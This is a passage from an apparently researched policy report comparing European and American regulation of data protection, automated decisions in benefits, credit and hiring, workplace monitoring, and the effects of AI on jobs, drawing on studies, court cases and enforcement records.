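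Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of a third of apps matters less than the fall in new ones. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have become popular. Using an economic model, Janssen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR lowers the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. This figure is much less certain than the count of exits, because it depends on the model's assumptions about apps that nobody made. But the study also had no good group of unaffected apps to compare the exits with, because the store is global and many developers serve Europe.

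Investors also became more cautious. In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States and found that the GDPR reduced the weekly number of deals in the EU by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. In their published 2021 article, they also found fewer deals and less money raised, and described these as short-run effects.

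The size of the investment effect is doubtful because investors can move money between the European and American companies being compared. If an investor moves $1 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston, Europe loses $1 million but the gap between the two groups grows by $2 million, so the comparison would exaggerate Europe's loss.

*The Bright Side of the GDPR* (Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which requiring consent can increase demand for a digital service, because people differ in how much they mind sharing their data. Someone who would avoid a service that takes their data might use it if they could refuse to share it. This could offset some of the losses, but the app data suggest that it did not in the first years.

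### Whether the GDPR helped the largest companies

A website that wants consent for tracking has a reason to use fewer tracking companies and to keep the ones it knows. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for EU visitors. Smaller vendors lost the most, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook.

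This is roughly what lawyers would have expected. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an introduction to the law, explains that the GDPR favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that depend on other companies' websites. Google can ask for consent when someone signs in to their email, while a small advertising firm has to rely on thousands of websites to ask on its behalf.

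Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. Defenders of the GDPR can therefore argue that the increase was temporary, but the number of vendors had also recovered by then, so much of the privacy gain was temporary too. Yu and colleagues still found a large gap in tracking in 2026, so either some of the gain lasted or later enforcement restored it.

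Defenders also blame weak enforcement, and the evidence on privacy supports them. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked the consent banners of 2,400 websites for nine months. After enforcement actions, the share of banners with a visible "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points. The websites had not been moving this way before. Without such pressure, bad designs can last for years. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) examined 18 companies that supply banners to websites and found that their designs still differed substantially, although the researchers had expected them to converge on a lawful standard.

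It is less clear that better enforcement would have reduced the economic costs. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, websites kept using fewer vendors and the market stayed more concentrated in only one category, advertising, which regulators had examined most closely. This suggests that strictly enforcing a consent rule increases both privacy and market concentration. Regulators could weaken this link by focusing on the largest companies, but they have been slow to do so.

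### Ireland and the largest fines

Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the important cases against them. A complaint about Facebook from a user in Vienna normally ends up in Dublin. According to a 2023 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Commission closed 83 per cent of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", a settlement with the person who complained. This may satisfy that person, but the company can continue treating everyone else the same way.

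The largest fines include €1.2 billion for Meta, €746 million for Amazon in Luxembourg in 2021 and €530 million for TikTok in Ireland in 2025. The Meta and TikTok fines were mainly for sending Europeans' data to the United States and China respectively, and only Amazon's was about advertising. Across the EU, Yu and colleagues count 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis.

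Companies can delay payment for years by appealing. In late 2025, the EU adopted a regulation to speed up the earlier stages. It sets deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations and will apply from April 2027.

American penalties can be as large as European ones. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine against Facebook in 2019, for breaking an earlier privacy settlement, is larger than any GDPR fine. Texas obtained about $1.4 billion each from Meta in 2024 and Google in 2025. Facebook also paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois biometric law, which lets individuals sue. A country can therefore punish companies heavily without a general privacy law, but only for conduct that a narrower law or settlement already forbids.

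### The Supreme Court and the phone carriers

The sale of phone location data shows how slow American enforcement can be. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint sold access to their customers' real-time locations, which reached other companies through middlemen. In 2018 it emerged that a Missouri sheriff had used one of those companies' services to track people without a warrant. Six years later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the carriers nearly $200 million for failing to protect the data or get customers' consent, according to Inside Towers' *Supreme Court Backs FCC in Fight With Carriers Over Fines*.

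AT&T and Verizon paid their FCC fines, then argued in court that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial first. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while another ruled against Verizon, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC.

The ruling is a limited victory for regulators. The FCC can still announce fines, but it may have to prove its case again in court to collect them. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the orders because they are only statements of the FCC's views and carriers need not pay right away. If a carrier refuses to pay, the government has to sue for the money, and the carrier can then have a jury trial.

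The fines were also small. AT&T's was about $57 million, or roughly four hours of its 2024 revenue. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which for AT&T would be almost $5 billion.

### California's deletion system

California's Delete Act of 2023 goes further than EU law in one respect, by letting residents use a single state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their data. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the list of requests at least every 45 days, delete what they hold on the people listed, and keep deleting any new data they acquire about them. The penalty is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days would owe $60 million.

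Europeans also have a legal right to demand deletion, but they must first find out which brokers hold their data and then write to each one. Few people will do that for hundreds of companies they have never heard of.

The Californian system covers only brokers, so an app that collected data from its own users does not have to delete it. Brokers may keep many public records, and credit reports fall under separate federal rules. People also have to sign up, so most Californians' data will probably stay on the market unless the state persuades many more of them to do so. The duty to delete took effect only four months ago, too recently to tell how well brokers comply.

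### The proposed changes to the GDPR

While some American states are tightening their rules, the EU is considering loosening its own. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act changes. The GDPR changes were more controversial. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, postponed a vote planned for 29 June because of disagreements. It agreed on a position on 21 October, but the changes are not law.

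The main proposal for AI would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system, so they would not need consent to train a model on personal data. The EU's data protection authorities advised in February that the change was unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states opposed it in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the Council had put it back in.

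How much this would change depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the new text would settle the question in the companies' favour. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an analysis on the German AI website KIberblick, finds that companies would still have to weigh these interests, because the new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which requires it.

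KIberblick's reading fits the text better. On that reading, the change would be smaller than Schrems suggests, since companies such as Meta already train on this basis. Still, the new article would make their position much harder to challenge in court. People would keep the right to object, but it does little for those who don't know that a developer has copied their data. For example, someone whose cousin posted a photograph of them in 2012 would have to guess which companies to write to.

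Stricter conditions would apply to sensitive data, such as health information. KIberblick explains that companies would not be allowed to collect such data deliberately for training. They would have to delete any they found in their training data or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from other companies.

Another change could matter more to data brokers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. But the Council added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, would not count as personal for a buyer who cannot identify the people in it. A broker might argue that this covers a list of advertising IDs and locations. The argument should fail if the list shows where each phone is at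 night, but an authority would have to prove that the buyer could identify the owners.

The Commission had proposed letting people set their cookie choice once in the browser and requiring websites to respect it. The Council rejected this. Germany and France had warned that it could harm European businesses, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council would instead stop requiring consent in more cases, such as when a website counts its own visitors anonymously. Websites would also have to let people refuse with one click and then wait four months before asking again. California already requires websites to honour a browser signal that opts people out of the sale of their data.

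Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's earlier draft for changing the GDPR's text without reforming how authorities enforce it. The studies lend this objection some support, since companies have responded to enforcement as well as to the law's wording.

The European Parliament, which must also agree, was expected to settle its position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

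## Automated decisions about benefits, jobs and credit

Governments and companies use much of the data they collect to decide who gets a benefit, a job or a loan. The worst known failures involve public benefits. In the Netherlands and in Michigan, agencies relying partly on software wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. The two cases look much alike, even though the Netherlands had European data protection law throughout and Michigan had nothing similar.

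### The Dutch childcare benefit

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimates of income and childcare hours, and the tax authority settles the amount later. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk. An official checked the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official was not told why the model had flagged an application. For years one of the model's inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen.

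The official then asked for contracts, invoices and proof that the parent had paid their own share of the cost, and often stopped the payments in the meantime. If a signature was missing, or the parent had paid slightly too little, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove a €300 contribution might have to repay all of it. The authority also labelled many parents grossly negligent, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

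The model helped decide whom officials checked, but it was only part of the cause. In some of the worst cases, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of all its clients. The checks were so ruinous because the authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim the full amount, a reading the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019.

The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful in July 2020 and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021,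 after the government had resigned.

### SyRI and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Dutch government had a second system, SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to find people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. It used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods and refused to disclose the risk model. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI. It ruled that the system's intrusion into private life was disproportionate because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom. The government did not appeal.

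Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The city left out nationality and gender and used 15 other characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, because other characteristics can substitute for nationality. The developers reduced this disparity by weighting the training cases differently.

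The city then tried Smart Check on real applications for three months in 2023. Bias reappeared, this time against Dutch citizens and women, and the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so Amsterdam dropped it. The testing was still a success, because the city found the problem before relying on the system.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated fraud detection system, in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two differed, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. A worker who earned $6,000 in January, then lost her job and claimed benefits in February, could therefore appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming.

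The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. She had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so $3,000 in benefits became a debt of $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. A fuller review covered 40,195 automated cases, of which 85 per cent were wrong, and 22,589 cases in which staff had taken some part, of which 44 per cent were wrong, for a total of roughly 44,000 false findings. The error rate was much lower when staff took part, but a rule that merely requires human involvement would not have prevented the errors in those cases.

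Claimants and legal aid lawyers exposed the problem, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. In 2022 the state supreme court ruled that victims could claim damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

| System | Start | How the problem came to light | End | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Risk model from 2013 | Ombudsman in 2017, then journalists and members of parliament | Harsh repayment rule ended in 2019 | Compensation from 2020, still incomplete years later |
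| SyRI | Law of 2014 | Lawsuit by civil society groups in 2018 | Struck down in 2020 | No general compensation |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Trial in 2023 | The city's own testing | Abandoned in 2023 | Little needed |
| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | Claimants, legal aid lawyers and a lawsuit in 2015 | Full automation ended in 2015 | Refunds from 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 |

Michigan stopped the automated findings after about two years, sooner than the Netherlands changed its approach. In both places, full compensation took most of a decade, and someone other than a regulator discovered the problem first.

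### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that does not provide public services will not have to do this assessment for a hiring tool.

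The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. In November the European Commission published a draft template for the assessment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 and that the duty to carry out assessments applies from 2 December 2027. Users of these systems will have to send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment if something relevant changes.

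With such a template, Dutch officials would have had to write down why the model used citizenship and what a parent could do about a mistake. But the agency that wants to use the system writes the assessment itself, and it has to notify the authority but doesn't need its approval. The template would probably not have covered the repayment rule, which had nothing to do with AI. In Amsterdam, careful preparation was not enough without a live trial.

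### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

For systems already in use, the main European safeguard is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

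Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left a large gap. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee sends the rejection.

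In February 2025 the court went further in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the score. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

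American law on credit decisions is about as strong as European law because Congress regulated these decisions long before lenders used AI. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get the reasons. If a lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. Applicants don't have to prove that the decision was fully automated to use these rights. Federal law has no comparable rule for most rejected job applicants.

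### Colorado's first law

Colorado tried to fill that gap with a law modelled on the European approach, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI used for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whether intentional or not. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year.

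Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to amend it before it took effect. Businesses complained that it was unworkable, especially for small firms. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes and only postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. On 17 March 2026, a working group that Polis had set up published a proposed replacement.

xAI sued on 9 April. According to HR Dive, it claimed that the 2024 law violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The free speech argument was that the law would force developers to build the state's opinions into their products. The Justice Department moved to join on 24 April, and three days later a judge paused enforcement with the state attorney general's agreement. Legislators then introduced the replacement, Senate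 Bill 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than two weeks later.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the state was probably responding to the lawsuit and the president's order. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, attribute the change mainly to business pressure and the working group, and think federal pressure mainly sped up the final vote. The dates fit Priebe and Riley's account better, but the replacement draft came three months after the order, and the new law dropped the provisions the order had criticised. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

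Because the 2024 law never applied, nobody can compare Colorado with its neighbours to learn whether a European-style law reduces discrimination in America.

### The law that replaced it

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the special duty to prevent discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Instead, companies must tell people when software "materially influences" an important decision about them, explain its role if the decision goes against them, and let them correct wrong data. People can also request a review by a person who has the power to overturn the decision, looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Many of Michigan's staff reviews would probably have fallen short of that standard. But companies have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

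The new law is broader in one respect. Priebe and Riley point out that it drops the old law's exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. A state agency could argue that this exclusion applies to a system like MiDAS, although the law otherwise covers public benefits.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties go up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the attorney general will probably depend on complaints and a few high-profile cases. EPIC's *Colorado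 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the law for not letting individuals sue, but the 2024 version did not let them either.

Enforcement may also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the April court order, which also covers any replacement law and lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's next motion. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the attorney general, and asks for at least a year after the final rules.

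California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems. They apply only to larger businesses and data traders, and only when software makes a decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, and it forbids them to use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

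### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs from 0 to 100. An employer receives 400 applications, and a recruiter interviews the 20 people with the highest scores without opening the other CVs. The table shows what the vendor, the employer and a rejected applicant must or can do. The entries for Germany in December 2027 apply if the vendor first sells the software after the high-risk duties begin on 2 December.

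| Place and date | Vendor | Employer | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, now | Must protect applicants' data under the GDPR; no high-risk duties yet | Must have a legal basis, tell applicants about automated decisions and get the works council's consent to the selection criteria, if there is a council | Can request their data, an explanation and human review, complain to a regulator, or sue for discrimination |
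| Germany, December 2027 | Must also manage risks, check the training data for bias, document the system, assess its own compliance and register the software | Must also appoint trained people to oversee it, keep logs, and inform applicants and staff | Can also ask what role the software played, even if a person made the final decision |
| Colorado, now | No duties specific to AI | Must not discriminate | Can sue for discrimination |
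| Colorado, December 2027 | Must tell the employer about intended uses, training data and known limits, and keep records for three years | Must give notice beforehand, explain the software's role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review | Can use these rights, complain to the attorney general, or sue for discrimination |
| New York City, now and December 2027 | No direct duty, but usually has to supply data for the audit | Must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants | Can complain to the city or sue for discrimination |
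| State without an AI law, now and December 2027 | No duties specific to AI | Must not discriminate | Can complain to a federal agency or sue for discrimination |

The German applicant currently has clearly stronger rights, but they come from the GDPR and labour law, not the AI Act. The American applicant may not learn that software was involved, except in places such as New York City and Illinois. By December 2027, the applicant in Colorado will have rights to notice and review that look fairly similar to the German ones. The larger remaining difference will be that only the German vendor has to check for bias before selling the software.

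The employer could also have the recruiter read all 400 CVs and give the score less weight than experience. New York City's law would then no longer apply, and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions probably wouldn't either. Colorado's new law would still apply if the score affected who got an interview. The AI Act would too, because its exemption for systems that pose no significant risk doesn't cover software that profiles people, as a CV scorer normally does.

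### Compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, and its record shows how much the choice of scope matters. Employers must publish an impact ratio for each race and sex:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law does not require any particular ratio.

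For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour per company searching the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if it relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets this test. Of the 26 companies that replied to the researchers, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from a lawful exemption.

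The published audits also look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That could be rational, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a bad ratio could become evidence in an expensive discrimination case.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found 17 in the same group. The city had received only two complaints, and three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right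 office. It has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The same problem could arise in Colorado, because employers there will also decide whether a score materially influences a decision. The AI Act gives employers less discretion over this, but companies selling hiring software will still assess their own compliance. If European authorities also wait for complaints from applicants who don't know how an employer rejected them, the Act's stricter text may make little difference.

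### Suing the software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday. All of them turned him down, once within an hour in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened people out. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the court refused to let the company behind the score avoid responsibility merely because a customer made the final decision. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications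 in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

A large damages award could change vendors' behaviour in every state, including those without an AI law. But such cases take years, and companies hold the evidence that applicants need. Applicants have also had less help from the federal government since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking rule excludes one group far more than another. This is the kind of discrimination that hiring software is most likely to cause. Individuals can still bring these cases themselves.

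### Monitoring at work

Employers also use software to watch and evaluate people after hiring them. In an OECD survey published in 2025, 90 per cent of American managers said their company used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers automatically. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent. The definition included scheduling software, so these figures do not measure how many workers are under close surveillance. A 2025 survey by the European Commission's research centre found that employers digitally tracked the working hours of 37 per cent of EU workers.

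Such tools are common in both the United States and Europe, so the law matters more for how employers may use them than for whether they use them. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If they disagree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore demand, for example, that managers see only team averages. Fewer than one in ten eligible German businesses have a works council, but those that do tend to be large, so councils represent roughly four in ten employees. In January 2024, however, a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the council's consent, because the employer could not see the data.

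The GDPR also applies in workplaces without a council. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined an Amazon warehouse company €32 million, partly because its scanners recorded interruptions in each worker's activity in excessive detail. Amazon appealed.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, so a call centre may not use its employees' voices to detect whether they are angry. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. According to the Commission's guidelines, it does not cover software that infers mood from the words of an email, although the GDPR still applies.

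The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who work through apps. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms such as Uber may not collect data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or gather data while they are not working. A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand a written explanation and a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights do not cover ordinary warehouse employees, even if software sets the pace of their work.

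The United States has no general federal limit on monitoring at work. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but in most states employers can monitor company devices without much restriction. Unions can bargain over monitoring, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to one. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. If an app automatically closes a driver's account in Lyon, the driver should be able to get a person to reconsider the decision within two weeks, while in most American states the driver depends on whatever appeal the company offers.

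## Jobs, wages and who receives the income from AI

The right to have a person review a dismissal is of little use if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Whether AI makes incomes more unequal depends on how much firms use it, what that does to jobs and pay, and how far taxes and benefits change the result. These are easy to confuse. For example, Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, but that doesn't mean more of them have lost jobs to it.

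### American workers use AI more

In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent in six European countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 3,000 workers in each country the same questions. The European rates ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in the United Kingdom.

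Businesses show a similar gap. In 2025, 7 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that about 20 per cent of European firms used it for some purpose. Adoption rates therefore depend heavily on the survey question. The workers surveyed came from an online panel, and their answers differed from an official household survey by about 10 percentage points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy, so the American lead is more certain than its exact size.

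Part of the American lead arises because a larger share of Americans have the kinds of jobs in which people everywhere use AI. Suppose 60 per cent of office workers and 20 per cent of other workers use AI in each of two countries. If half the workers in one country and 40 per cent in the other have office jobs, the first country's overall rate will be 4 percentage points higher. Price does not explain the lead, because a ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in Europe and the basic version is free.

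Bick and colleagues did this calculation using workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and workplace size. Differences in these characteristics account for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap, or 55 per cent, and for all of Sweden's gap with the United States. The United Kingdom, by contrast, has a lower rate than expected from its mix of workers and firms.

Nearly all of the rest disappears once the calculation includes whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Encouragement is more common in firms that reward good performance and deal with poor performance, and more American workers describe their employers this way. This is a correlation, and encouragement may be as much a result of adoption as a cause, since a firm that finds AI useful will tell its staff to use it.

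By users' own estimates, AI saved American workers 2.3 per cent of their working hours and European workers 1.4 per cent, counting those who did not use it. Bick and colleagues also found that productivity grew faster up to 2024 in European industries with higher AI adoption, and that it had not grown faster in the same industries between 2015 and 2019, but they do not claim that AI caused the growth. The productivity gap between the United States and Europe is much older than generative AI. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose by 85 per cent in the United States and by 29 per cent in the euro area.

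### Fewer entry-level jobs in both places

If AI adoption determined job losses, American workers should have lost more jobs than Europeans. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, tests this by following employment at large firms from January 2021 to October 2025. It uses about 21 million job records from the United States and 9 million from the EU, which the company Revelio Labs builds from online CVs. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, estimated from the tone of news coverage about AI and each occupation's tasks.

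A firm may shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as expensive loans or weak sales. The researchers therefore compared jobs within the same firm in the same month:

expected employment in a group = the firm's usual staffing of that group × the firm's overall change that month × the change linked to exposure

If a bank cuts its least exposed junior jobs by 10 per cent and its most exposed ones by 14.5 per cent, the method attributes a 10 per cent fall in both groups to the bank's general situation. The most exposed jobs have then fallen by a further 5 per cent, from 90 to 85.5 per cent of their original number.

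Entry-level employment fell by 8.6 per cent in the United States and 8.1 per cent in the EU between October 2022, the month before the release of ChatGPT, and October 2025. In both places, employment within firms fell by about 3 per cent in the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed ones. For junior jobs one level higher, the relative fall was 5.3 per cent in the United States and 4.0 per cent in the EU. Bagnoli and colleagues do not think the differences between the two places are large enough to say that either has had more disruption.

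Europe's stricter dismissal laws therefore don't seem to have helped young workers much. This is plausible because the laws protect people who already have a job, and a firm can reduce its junior staff by hiring fewer of them.

Senior jobs fared differently in the EU and the United States. In the EU, the losses were concentrated in junior jobs, while senior jobs in highly exposed occupations grew as a share of employment. In the 300 largest American firms, exposed senior jobs shrank as well. In customer service, for example, the most junior workers lost ground in both places, but employment one level above them grew clearly only in the EU. European labour law might explain the difference, since it tends to protect longer-serving staff, but the study did not test any particular law.

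AI may not have caused all of this. When ChatGPT appeared, interest rates were rising and the technology industry's hiring boom was ending. Comparing jobs within a firm controls for shocks that affect all of them equally, but not for shocks that affect programmers more than receptionists. Multinationals with enough staff in both places appear in both samples, so a global hiring policy could make the American and European results look more alike. The study also leaves out small firms, which employ a large part of the workforce in countries such as Italy.

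Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and an industry's total employment in Europe or the United States. An industry can hire fewer beginners without reducing total employment if it hires more experienced people. At the firms Bagnoli and colleagues studied, employment at the level above junior rose by 17.2 per cent in the EU and 10.3 per cent in the United States.

Announced layoffs are a weaker guide to AI's effect on jobs. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026), a paper proposing a new index of living standards, reports that American employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, up from 4,247 in 2023. The 2025 figure was 4.5 per cent of all the cuts they announced. In the first quarter of 2026 they blamed AI for 27,645. Employers may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales, and the count misses jobs that disappear because employers stop hiring. No other large rich economy publishes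 a comparable count, so these figures can't show whether Europe is doing better.

### Danish pay records

Researchers in Denmark can study AI users more closely because they can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links these records to survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, teachers and customer service staff. The paper compares the earnings of workers who had adopted chatbots with those of similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

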